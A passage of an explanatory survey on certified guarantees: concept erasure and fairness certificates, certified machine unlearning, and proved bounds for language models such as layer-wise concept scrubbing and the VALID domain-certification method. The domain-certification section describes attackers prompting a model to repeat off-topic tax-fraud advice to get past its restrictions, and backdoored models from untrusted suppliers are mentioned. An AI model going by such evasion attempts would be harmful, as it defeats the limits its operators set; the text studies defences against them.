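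LEACE's certificate doesn't supply the starting assumption, since a cut-off guessed sex correctly 75% of the time in the squaring example.

With more outcomes the bound fails. Recall the applicants whose income and debts reveal sex only together, and whose data LEACE leaves unchanged. Write +1 for high and −1 for low, so that men are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Now let the bank assign each applicant to one of four products by the highest of four linear scores:

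| Applicant (income, debts) | A: income + debts | B: −income − debts | C: income − debts | D: debts − income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (1, 1) | **2** | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Man (−1, −1) | −2 | **2** | 0 | 0 |
| Woman (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | **2** | −2 |
| Woman (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 | **2** |

Every product's score has the same average for men and women, as the certificate guarantees. But only men get products A and B, and only women get C and D. Choosing the product with the highest score is a nonlinear step, which alone can expose the attribute.

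A yes-or-no classifier could also do considerable damage in this example, by approving only the men at (1, 1). The difference between yes-or-no classifiers and those with more outcomes can be much larger. Suppose 100 equally common points are spaced evenly around a circle, alternating between men and women. A straight line cuts off a run of neighbouring points, in which the numbers of men's and women's points differ by at most one, so any linear yes-or-no classifier has an approval gap of at most two percentage points. A classifier with 100 outcomes, one for each point, identifies everyone's sex.

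Ravfogel and colleagues tested real vectors, the BERT representations of biographies. They edited these until linear classifiers could guess gender at most two percentage points more accurately than always naming the more common one. Ordinary classifiers that told two professions apart then leaked little about gender. But when the researchers trained a classifier's output categories to reveal gender, four to eight categories were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. These categories were artificial, so an ordinary classifier of eight professions might not leak as much. Still, the result refutes an earlier argument that a linear output layer, such as the one a language model uses to score possible next words, can't recover what a linear method erased.

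### From the fitting sample to new people

LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the sample used to fit it, because the direction it removes is slightly wrong for the wider population. In the CelebA test, a linear attacker scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data but 0.538 to 0.554 on new people.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a rough estimate of this leftover. After rescaling the vectors so that their variance within each group is about 1 in every direction, the squared distance between the groups' averages is about

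(d − 1) / (n·p·(1 − p)),

where d is the number of dimensions, n the size of the fitting sample and p the share of one group. With 768 dimensions, 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and normally distributed vectors, a linear guesser who knew the leftover direction could reach an AUROC of about 0.65. Bringing that down to 0.55 would take roughly 97,000 people. An actual attacker has to estimate the direction from limited data and does worse.

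This problem affects TC-LEACE more because it has to estimate a direction within each outcome. Only 170 of the radiographs show a tube but no pneumothorax, and each fitting sample includes about 100 of them. This is probably why a linear attacker did slightly better against TC-LEACE (0.624 within diagnoses) than against LEACE (0.606).

The researchers also fitted both erasers on the same images they would release, to separate sampling error from the conflict between the two targets. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis then scored 0.564 against LEACE for patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 for patients with one. Against TC-LEACE, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483. The conflict is measurable, but much of the linear leakage in the main test came from estimating the edit on other patients. A hospital can avoid that part of the leakage by fitting the edit on its whole release, but not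 for patients it adds later.

### Populations that differ from the training data

A larger sample doesn't help if next year's applicants come from a different population. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on a classifier's average loss, such as its error rate, that holds for every fair distribution close to the training population. A fair distribution here is a population in which men and women repay at the same rate.

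They measure closeness by the Hellinger distance H. If p and q are the shares of each kind of person in the two populations, then

H² = 1 − Σ √(p·q).

The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no kind of person in common.

In the simplest version, only the sizes of four cells can change: men who repay, men who default, women who repay and women who default. The mix of people within each cell stays the same, so the classifier's error rate in each cell does too. Sex and repayment are independent in a fair distribution, so the share of men and the repayment rate fully describe it. Finding the worst fair distribution is a convex optimization problem that a standard solver can solve exactly.

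Half of the bank's original applicants are men, and 80% of the men and 60% of the women repay. Suppose the classifier has the error rates below, and the bank allows a distance of up to 0.2.

| Cell | Share in training data | Error rate | Share in the worst fair distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repay | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Men who default | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Women who repay | 30% | 10% | 30% |
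| Women who default | 20% | 40% | 34% |

The overall error rate is 15% in the training data and about 21% in the worst fair distribution, so the certificate is about 21%. If the bank allowed a distance of less than about 0.08, there would be no certificate, because no population that close has equal repayment rates.

The certificate in this example doesn't cover the bank's present applicants, whose repayment rates differ, or any future population in which those rates still differ. It also limits the average error, not the gap between men and women. Kang and colleagues prove that if the error rate is at most ε in every cell, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds are at most ε in any fair distribution. Here the highest cell error is 40%, so this result guarantees only that the gaps are at most 40 percentage points. The bank also has to choose the distance itself, since the training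 data can't show how much the applicants will change.

A second version also lets the people within each cell change, but it needs the variance of the loss in each cell and gives a looser bound. Kang and colleagues tested both versions with small neural networks on six data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and compared each certificate with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated fair distributions. When only the cell sizes changed, the certificate was usually close to the highest loss they found.

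The certificate also has to allow for sampling error in every cell, which the long version of the paper does with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. With 2,000 applicants, the bank would have about 200 men who default. If it measured an error rate of 20% among these men, it would have to allow for a true rate as high as 31% to be 90% confident in all the estimates together. That calculation is valid only if the bank didn't train the classifier on these applicants, although Kang and colleagues describe the sample as the training data.

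Later work considers other kinds of shift. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) argues that earlier guarantees suit only particular kinds of shift, require knowing the future population, or keep the mix of groups fixed. It defines fairness as stability when that mix changes, so its guarantee covers every mix and the bank doesn't have to predict one.

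### When the attribute almost determines the outcome

Training data can also associate the attribute and the outcome so strongly that erasing one destroys most information about the other. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a limit that holds for every removal method. Let A be sex, Y repayment and Z the edited representation. Then

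I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y|A).

The left side is the information the representation keeps about repayment. The right side is the sum of the information the representation keeps about sex and the uncertainty about repayment that remains once sex is known.

A short proof starts from the fact that Z carries at least as much information about Y and A together as about Y alone. The information about both is I(Z; A) plus whatever Z adds about Y once A is known. That addition can't exceed H(Y|A), the uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known.

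With equal numbers of men and women and repayment rates of 80% and 30%, H(Y|A) is 0.80 bits, compared with 0.99 bits of uncertainty about repayment overall, so a good predictor may still be possible after perfect erasure. If 99% of men and 1% of women repaid, the limit would be 0.08 bits out of 1, and if sex determined repayment, it would be zero. These are upper limits, so a method may keep much less information about repayment than they allow.

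Li and colleagues tested six removal methods on CelebA photographs, with blond hair as the outcome and sex as the attribute. They trained only on blond women and non-blond men, so that sex determined hair colour. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, an ordinary classifier was right 66.1% of the time and the six methods between 63.2% and 66.8%. The methods kept their accuracy because they failed to erase sex, and none reduced the estimated information about it by more than 3.5%. In a similar test on Adult, with income as the outcome, every method did about as well as chance on a balanced test set and removed no measurable information about sex.

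The methods start to fail before the association is perfect. In a standard test, each handwritten digit has its own colour in training, and the classifier must then read digits in random colours. Earlier papers reported results only for colours that varied enough to keep the association moderate. When Li and colleagues reduced the variation further, every method eventually did no better than an ordinary classifier. They warn that strong associations are most likely in small data sets, such as medical ones.

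If the association is an accident of the sample, the bank can escape the limit by using data in which the association is weaker. *SABAF* (2023), a follow-up, states that success requires the existence of a distribution in which the attribute doesn't determine the outcome. Under its definition, such a distribution exists whenever the outcome varies at all, since one can construct it on paper by making the input, outcome and attribute independent. The practical obstacle is getting samples from such a distribution.

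Their method needs extra samples labelled with the attribute but not with the outcome. It uses these samples to train a filter to replace the attribute with a neutral value and preserve everything else, then applies the filter to the original training data. With extra photographs of faces, accuracy on the balanced CelebA test rose from 66.1% to 71.5%. On Adult, where the extra records came from the original training set with the incomes hidden, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 74.9%. The estimated information about sex fell by 18% on CelebA and 35% on Adult, so most of it remained even with the extra data.

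## Proofs that training records have been removed

Retraining on the retain set removes the influence of deleted records, but it takes about as much compute as the original training, and the bank would have to repeat it for every deletion request. Certified unlearning replaces retraining with an update that uses less compute, and provides a proof that the result is statistically close to a model produced without the forget set.

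### What ε and δ mean

Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting weights, so one data set can lead to many different models. The proof therefore compares two probability distributions. Let U be the model after unlearning and R the reference model, produced without the forget set. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ S) + δ, and

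P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ S) + δ.

S can be any property that an observer might check, such as "gives the deleted customer's application a score above 0.9". The inequalities must hold for every data set and every permitted deletion request.

With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so if 10% of reference models have some property, up to 27% of unlearned models may have it (plus δ, which is usually tiny). An auditor given the full weights of a model that is equally likely to be an unlearned one or a reference one can then guess which it is correctly at most 73% of the time. The limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 99.995% at ε = 10.

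The definition needs both inequalities. Suppose the reference procedure returns model A or model B with equal probability, and unlearning always returns A. With ε = 0.7 and δ = 0, the first inequality holds, because 1 is less than 2.01 × 0.5. The second fails, because B has a 50% chance under the reference procedure and no chance after unlearning. An observer who sees B therefore knows that it did not come from unlearning.

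Definitions of certified removal differ in the reference model they compare the unlearned model with. Guo and colleagues use a model retrained without the deleted record. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning steps. Under their definition, a procedure that replaces every model with random numbers has a perfect certificate, with ε = 0, so accuracy needs separate evidence.

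### Differential privacy

Differential privacy applies the same two inequalities to the original training. Any two data sets that differ in one record must lead to nearly the same distribution of models. If the bank trained its model this way, it can keep the model unchanged when a customer asks for deletion, because the model never depended much on her record.

The guarantee weakens as more customers' records are removed. A model with ε = 0.01 for one customer has ε = 1 for 100 customers, and δ grows even faster. Training also has to limit every customer's influence on the model before anyone has asked for deletion, which usually reduces accuracy a lot.

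Unlearning only has to remove the influence of people who ask, whereas differential privacy limits the influence of everyone in the training data. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training records and copies the answer of the most similar one. It is not differentially private, because it contains everyone's record. But deleting one record gives exactly the same classifier as training without it, so ε = 0 for removal.

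### One Newton step for a linear model

Guo and colleagues certify deletion for linear models such as logistic regression. Training minimizes the sum of the records' losses plus a penalty on large weights, whose strength is λ. At the minimum, the gradient of this total is zero, because the records' pulls on the weights cancel out. Deleting a record removes its pull, so the gradient of the remaining loss is no longer zero. The method moves the weights from w to

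w⁻ = w + H⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the deleted record's share of the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss. This is one step of Newton's method for finding the new minimum.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which it predicts as every customer's debt, and the loss for a customer with debt y is ½(w − y)². With debts of 1, 2 and 6 (in thousands of dollars) and no penalty, the best weight is the average, 3. The customer who owes 6 asks for deletion. Her share of the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, and the two remaining customers each contribute 1 to the second derivative, for a total of 2. The step gives 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, the average of the remaining debts, 1 and 2.

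For squared-error losses, the step always reaches the retrained weights exactly. In logistic regression, the second derivatives change along the way, so the step misses slightly and leaves a small gradient. If no record's feature vector is longer than 1, Guo and colleagues' bound on the length of this leftover gradient is

1/(λ²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of records before the deletion. With 100,000 records and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1.

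Being close to the retrained weights doesn't prove removal, as Guo and colleagues show with a regression in which each record alone determines one coefficient. For example, the bank's form might have a box for every occupation, and only one customer might be a lighthouse keeper. If training starts from zero or penalizes large weights, the coefficient for lighthouse keepers is nonzero only if the training data included her file. An approximate deletion might shrink that coefficient from 0.5 to 0.0001. The model is then extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.0001 knows that the bank had a lighthouse keeper as a customer.

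To hide such traces, the bank adds a term b·w to the loss during the original training, where b is a random vector. Every coefficient then becomes slightly random, including those for occupations that no customer has. Let u be the gradient left over after the Newton step. The unlearned weights are exactly optimal for the noise b − u, so retraining without the record would have produced the same model if the bank had drawn b − u instead of b. If b is typically much larger than u, the two draws are almost equally likely. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the bound on the leftover gradient.

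The leftovers add up over successive deletions, and the bank has to retrain once their total exceeds what the noise can hide. Guo and colleagues use the actual data to calculate a bound on the leftovers at each deletion, and this bound is several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one. Deleting an unusual record adds more to the total. In a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits had much more influence on the weights than typical ones.

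In a test with a million photographs of scenes, the researchers trained linear classifiers on features from a network pretrained on public images. At ε = 1, allowing for more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The certificate covers only the linear classifiers, on the assumption that nobody will ask to delete the public images. If the features were trained on private data, the feature network must be differentially private, and its ε is added to that of the linear layer. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, this combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

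### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The Newton proof needs a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. Koloskova and colleagues' method makes no assumption about the loss:

1. Scale the weight vector down if its length exceeds C₀.
2. Compute the gradient on retained data and scale it down if its length exceeds C₁.
3. Take a step with learning rate γ, optionally shrink the weights (weight decay), and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
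4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T updates, then fine-tune normally on the retained data.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one from the original model and one from a model trained without the forget set. After the first step, the two weight vectors are at most 2C₀ apart. Neither run uses the forget set again, so the distance between the starting points is its only remaining trace. Each gradient step can widen the distance by at most 2γC₁, whatever the loss looks like, and the noise blurs it. Without weight decay, it is enough to have

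σ² = 9 log(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

Increasing T helps by spreading the noise over more steps, but only until T reaches C₀/(C₁γ). Beyond that, the distance that the gradient steps may add outweighs the benefit. The final fine-tuning needs no noise, because further computation on retained data cannot reveal anything more about the forget set.

Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from a network with 20,000 weights, using ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives the number of passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

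| Accuracy | Retraining | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

The saving was smaller at more useful levels of accuracy. With features from a public network and a small trainable network on top, noisy fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% after 32 passes, while retraining took 34. A version with differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

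The noise can sharply reduce the model's accuracy. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on each of 20,000 weights forms a vector with a length of about 35 at every step, while the gradient moves the weights by at most 0.1. Accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of normal fine-tuning. The problem is worse in larger networks, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of fine-tuning.

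### Adding noise one block at a time

Dolgova and Stich divide the weight space into blocks and run noisy fine-tuning on one block at a time, with the others frozen. The standard deviation of the noise stays the same, but with four blocks the noise vector at each step is half as long. The privacy losses add up across blocks, so each block gets a share of the total privacy budget.

They also replace the worst-case starting distance of 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. To get the estimate, they train ten pairs of models with the same random seeds, one model in each pair on the original data and the other on altered data, and choose a conservative value from the measured distances.

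With both changes and four blocks, ViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to about 42% during unlearning at ε = 50, then recovered to 90%. The researchers also deleted every handwritten 5 from a digit classifier at ε = 75. Test accuracy was 88.1% with blocks and 14.2% without them, compared with 89.3% for retraining. They then deleted one CIFAR-10 class at a time from ResNet-18, a common image network. Accuracy averaged 83.8%, compared with 85.3% for retraining, and deletion took less than a minute, while retraining took 44 minutes.

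The certificates behind these results are weak. At ε = 30, the lowest value in the ViT-Tiny tests, e^ε is about ten trillion. For ResNet-18, ε was 165,000, so e^ε has more than 71,000 digits. Both inequalities would still hold even if an auditor could tell unlearned models from reference models almost every time. The deleted images passed a test in which an attacker tries to recognize training data, but so did images deleted by several methods that have no certificate.

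The estimated distance is another weak point. Even if all ten pairs were within the chosen bound, the bank could be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of such pairs would exceed it. That limit is far above the failure probability of 0.00001 in most of the certificates. If the true distance is twice the estimate, the part of ε that depends on it quadruples.

A very large ε can make a certificate almost meaningless, as a result in Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, illustrates. For models with d weights whose loss has a single, well-curved minimum, they calculate the smallest possible error after deleting m of n records. Apart from constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the loss, it is

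1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

Retraining achieves 1/n + (m/n)². Until ε is about as large as d, no unlearning method can be much more accurate than retraining in the worst case, so its only advantage is speed. When ε is much larger than d, the best method almost always returns a model close to the original, which learned from the forget set. It still satisfies the definition because the reference procedure has a tiny chance of returning a model from a wide region that includes the original, and multiplying that chance by e^ε is enough to satisfy the inequality. In a linear model with 20 weights, ε = 165 would shrink the second term by a factor of about three million.

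### Scaling the noise to the retained data

Methods borrowed from differential privacy usually scale their noise to the largest change that a record could cause in any data set. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) point out that noise for unlearning only has to cover the largest change that deleted records could have caused alongside the retained records, because the unlearned model and its reference share those retained records.

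Suppose the bank publishes its customers' median income, and incomes can range from zero to $1 million. The retained customers earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. A sixth customer could have moved the median by at most $5,000, whatever she earned. In the worst case, three customers earn nothing and two earn $1 million, and a sixth who earns $1 million would move the median by $500,000. Noise scaled to the bank's own retain set can therefore be 100 times smaller than noise scaled to the worst case.

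This shortcut doesn't work for differential privacy, which compares data sets that differ in one record. Each data set would have its own noise level, which could itself reveal which one the bank had used. In unlearning, the noise level is calculated from the same retained records on both sides of the comparison. The resulting certificate doesn't protect the retained customers, because the amount of noise may reveal information about their data.

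The gain for linear models comes from the curvature that the retained data usually add to the loss. Worst-case methods count only the curvature from the penalty on large weights. If the data make the loss ten times as curved as the penalty alone does, the Newton step needs a thousandth of the noise. Heinzler and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on 10,000 handwritten digits, at ε = 1. With weak penalties, which often give the best retrained models, worst-case noise made the predictions nearly random, while the smaller noise kept accuracy close to that of retraining. They first had to compress each image to between 15 and 50 numbers, because with the original images the loss had almost no curvature in some directions. They leave efficient estimates for modern large-scale models to future work.

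### Replaying the training run

A developer who keeps detailed records can avoid adding noise. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs a training run so that the developer can later repeat it without selected examples. For each small batch, the log stores the examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate and the position in the update schedule. To delete some examples, the developer loads the last checkpoint saved before the run used any of them, then repeats the rest of the run with each deleted example replaced by a dummy of weight zero.

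On fixed hardware and software, every step is deterministic, so the replay should produce the same weights, bit for bit, as a run in which the deleted examples had no effect. Abdullah X confirmed this for two models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. In each case, the weights and the optimizer's internal state matched those of a separately executed reference run. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison would not reveal an error in the shared part.

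The method has to be in place before training starts, and the developer needs a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the first deleted example. The tests covered further training of models that had already been released, so the method couldn't delete anything from the original pre-training. The tests also used a single graphics processor with pinned software versions. The log is small (4.1 megabytes for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint), but it retains the identifiers of the deleted examples. Regulators might object if those identifiers reveal who the people in the examples are.

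The guarantee also holds for only one reference. If the retained examples move up to fill the gaps left by the removed ones, training produces different weights, because the result depends on the order of the examples.

Replay saves time only when the deleted examples are all late in the run. For the small Pythia model, deleting 1% of the data from late in the run meant repeating 41% of the updates. If the deleted examples are scattered at random, the first is probably near the beginning. Deleting one random example requires repeating half of the run on average, and deleting 20 requires repeating 95%. Deleting a random 5% of the data from the larger Pythia model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

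### Deleting a column instead of a row

A bank may want to remove an entire feature from a trained model, such as the sex entry on every application. Guo and colleagues' argument extends to this case if the model is linear. The retained data are all the records with that column set to zero, and the bank takes a Newton step towards the best weights for those data. With a squared-error loss, the step reaches those weights exactly, so the proof requires no added noise.

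With logistic regression, the noise still has to hide the leftover gradient, but the worst-case bound on that gradient is much larger because deleting a column changes every record. This bound grows in proportion to the number of records, whereas the bound for deleting one record shrinks as the data set grows. A useful certificate therefore depends on a much tighter bound calculated from the actual data, and is most likely for a feature that the model hardly used.

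Removing an attribute from photographs is harder, since no single column contains it. *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) splits an image classifier into a part that computes features and a part that classifies them. During training, a small additional network estimates how much information the features contain about the unwanted attribute, and the training loss penalizes higher estimates. The paper defines success as matching the distribution of features that would arise without the attribute. But training only lowers an estimate of the remaining information, so the method provides no certificate that the distributions match.

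Even a perfect certificate for a deleted sex column has limited value to the bank, because it shows only that the model is equivalent to one retrained without that column, and a retrained model can still use proxies for sex.

### Accuracy, speed and the original training algorithm

Koloskova and colleagues' proof applies to any starting weights, however the bank obtained them. Dolgova and Stich argue that a certificate of this kind can't guarantee both good accuracy and less computation than retraining. Suppose that a fixed number of unlearning steps turns the trained model into an accurate one 95% of the time. The certificate also covers the same steps run from random weights, so with ε = 1 the chance of failure from there is at most 2.72 × 5%, or about 14%. The bank could therefore train an accurate model from scratch in the same number of steps, so unlearning is no faster than the best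 way to retrain.

Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that the argument does not prove impossibility. It assumes that retraining to 86% reliability takes about as long as retraining to 95%, which may not be true of every model.

A proof can avoid the argument by using facts about the original training algorithm. Guo and colleagues' certificate requires the original weights to be the exact minimum of a known loss, which random weights are not. Dolgova and Stich's certificate assumes that the original and retrained models are close together. Both certificates therefore apply in fewer cases. A bank that doesn't know how its supplier trained a model can't check either condition.

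The argument also casts doubt on Koloskova and colleagues' view that the quick recovery after noisy fine-tuning comes from useful information that survived from the original model. In the CIFAR-10 run whose accuracy fell almost to zero, weight decay halved the weights at each of the 30 steps, leaving about a billionth of their original values. The noisy steps may instead have produced a better starting point for training than the usual random weights. Applying the same steps to random weights would test this.

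### What a valid certificate can leave behind

An unlearned model may still recognize slightly altered versions of a deleted example. Suppose a company deletes a woman's photograph from a face-recognition model. The model no longer identifies her from that photograph, but it does if a few pixels are changed. If 20% of reference models recognize at least one such altered version, a certificate with ε = 1 allows up to 54% of unlearned models to do so. Testing only the original photograph would not detect this difference between unlearned and reference models.

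Some of this recognition may come from other pictures of her in the retain set rather than from the deleted photograph. Even with ε = 0, 20% of unlearned models would recognize an altered version of the photograph.

The certificate covers only the records that someone has named. If a customer has a joint loan with her husband, his file may contain her address and income. Deleting her file leaves his in place, and the certificate is still correct. The proof doesn't address how to find every record that contains her information.

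Exact deletion can also leave behaviour almost unchanged. Abdullah X used replay to remove 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors from the Llama model's training data. The cumulative distributions of scores on the deleted questions before and after removal differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The model may have learned little about those authors in the first place, but Abdullah X draws no conclusion about the cause.

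*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a method for predicting, without retraining, whether deleting training data will change a particular output. For example, an artist could ask how likely a model would have been to produce a certain picture if its training data had excluded her work. If the predicted probability is almost the same as the original model's, removing her work would not stop the model from producing the picture. The developer does extra computation during training and stores a compressed description of how the model responds to small changes in the weight given to each example. With more computation and storage, the developer can make the prediction error as small as desired. The proof assumes that the output is not too sensitive to small changes in the training data, and Gunn has checked this assumption only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal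 language model.

Finally, the certificate covers only the new model. Someone who kept a copy of the old model can compare the two, and Heinzler and colleagues cite attacks that use this comparison to recover information about deleted or retained records. A differentially private model avoids this problem for small deletions because the bank never has to release a second version.

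## Attempts to prove limits on general models

A language model answers any prompt with a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than with a single decision that a proof could cover. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁸ possible answers of 20 tokens. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful ones, so a certificate has to bound the total instead, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

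Three methods come closest to certifying a general model. Concept scrubbing erases a concept at every layer of a language model. Domain certification bounds the probability of off-topic answers. Backdoor removal without detection corrects hidden misbehaviour in a model from an untrusted supplier, but its proofs cover only functions with a simple structure.

### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

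A language model computes a new vector for each token at every layer. If a developer erases a concept at one layer, later layers may work it out again from nonlinear traces or from neighbouring words. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the LEACE edit at each layer in turn:

1. Label each token in a sample of text for the concept, and compute the vectors that enter the first layer.
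2. Fit the edit to these vectors and apply it.
3. Pass the edited vectors through the layer, then repeat step 2 at the next one.

The order of the edits matters because each one changes the vectors that reach later layers. If the developer fitted every edit to the original model, the later edits would equalize the wrong averages. The older method that removed 360 dimensions from BERT's vectors makes a model output gibberish when used at several layers.

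In the main experiment, the researchers scrubbed each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from seven language models, using labels from an automatic tagging program. They fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured each model's loss on another 4.2 million. The loss is the average number of bits it takes to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions, so a lower loss means better predictions.

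| Model | Original | Random directions removed | LEACE | Shao and colleagues' method | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
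| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The random control, which removes as many directions as LEACE, barely affects most of the models, so the much larger loss under LEACE must come from the particular directions it removes. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE lowers the typical probability of the correct next five letters from about 9% to about 0.25%. The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech.

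Shao and colleagues' method also achieves linear guardedness, so it gets the same certificate, but it raises the loss more in every model. It doesn't adjust for correlations between features, so it destroys more information unrelated to parts of speech. The certificate doesn't limit how much of this unrelated information a method can destroy.

LEACE also causes some of this damage. The last column of the table gives the loss of a baseline that predicts each token only from its overall frequency. Three of the scrubbed Pythia models do worse than this baseline. Losing part-of-speech information can't fully explain that, because the baseline has no information about the preceding words, including their parts of speech.

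Even a perfect guarantee at every layer doesn't prove that the network can't use the concept. The guarantee covers linear predictors applied to the input of one layer, but the layers are nonlinear. Suppose two entries of each vector distinguish nouns from verbs only in combination, as income and debts did for men and women. LEACE leaves such entries unchanged. Each layer can pass them on, and the last layer, whose output isn't edited, can combine them to identify the part of speech and use it to predict the next word.

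Real models may not hide concepts in this way. *LEACE* cites interpretability research which found that networks encode many features linearly, and the large losses in the table are consistent with that finding. But nobody trained these models to get around the edits. *LEACE* leaves open whether a model trained with scrubbing in place would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, and it calls for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) targets nonlinear information directly and finds that a concept becomes harder to recover as the edit keeps fewer dimensions. Its evidence is that trained classifiers fail to recover the concept, which does not prove that every classifier must fail.

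### Bounding the probability of an off-topic answer

A health service may want its chatbot to discuss only medicine, but telling the model to stay on topic isn't enough. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), language models typically accepted more than 95% of the questions in their assigned field, but they were much worse at refusing off-topic questions, especially those adapted to get past them. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a proved bound that holds for every prompt, including attacks not yet invented.

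Their algorithm, VALID, combines a capable general model L with a small guide model G that has learned only from permitted text. Given a prompt x, it works as follows:

1. L generates an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The algorithm computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide would write the same text without any prompt.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where k is a threshold the developer chooses, the user receives the answer.
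4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

For every prompt x, the probability that the user receives the answer y is then at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The bound follows from the check in step 3, which accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). A single attempt therefore produces y and passes the check with at most that probability, and T attempts do so with at most T times that probability. The prompt doesn't appear in the bound because the guide never receives it.

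Suppose k = 2, which allows a factor of 4 per token, and T = 1. L writes two answers of 20 tokens each, one about medicine and one about how to commit tax fraud.

| Answer | L, per token | Guide, per token | Ratio per token | Result | Bound for any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 10% | 5% | 2 | Accepted | (4 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tax fraud | 10% | 1% | 10 | Rejected | (4 × 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁸ |

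An attacker could ask L to repeat the tax advice word for word, which might raise the probability L gives the advice to nearly 100% per token. The ratio would then be nearly 100, so the check would still reject the answer. The advice can pass only if the prompt makes L give it an average probability of 4% per token or less, and L is then extremely unlikely to write it.

The bound is for one exact string of text, and there are many ways to explain tax fraud. Emde and colleagues consider the total over all off-topic answers intractable, so they take a finite list of off-topic texts and certify the largest bound for any text on the list, which they call ε. They suggest that a developer whose system handles ten requests per second, and who can tolerate one answer from the list per year, should aim for ε ≈ 10⁻⁹. At about 315 million requests a year, this would limit each text to about 0.3 appearances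 a year. With 1,000 texts on the list, however, the certificate would allow up to 315 appearances a year in total.

The bounds for all off-topic answers of 20 tokens add up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times the guide's total probability of writing such an answer. This sum is below 1 only if that probability is less than about one in a trillion.

### What domain certification costs

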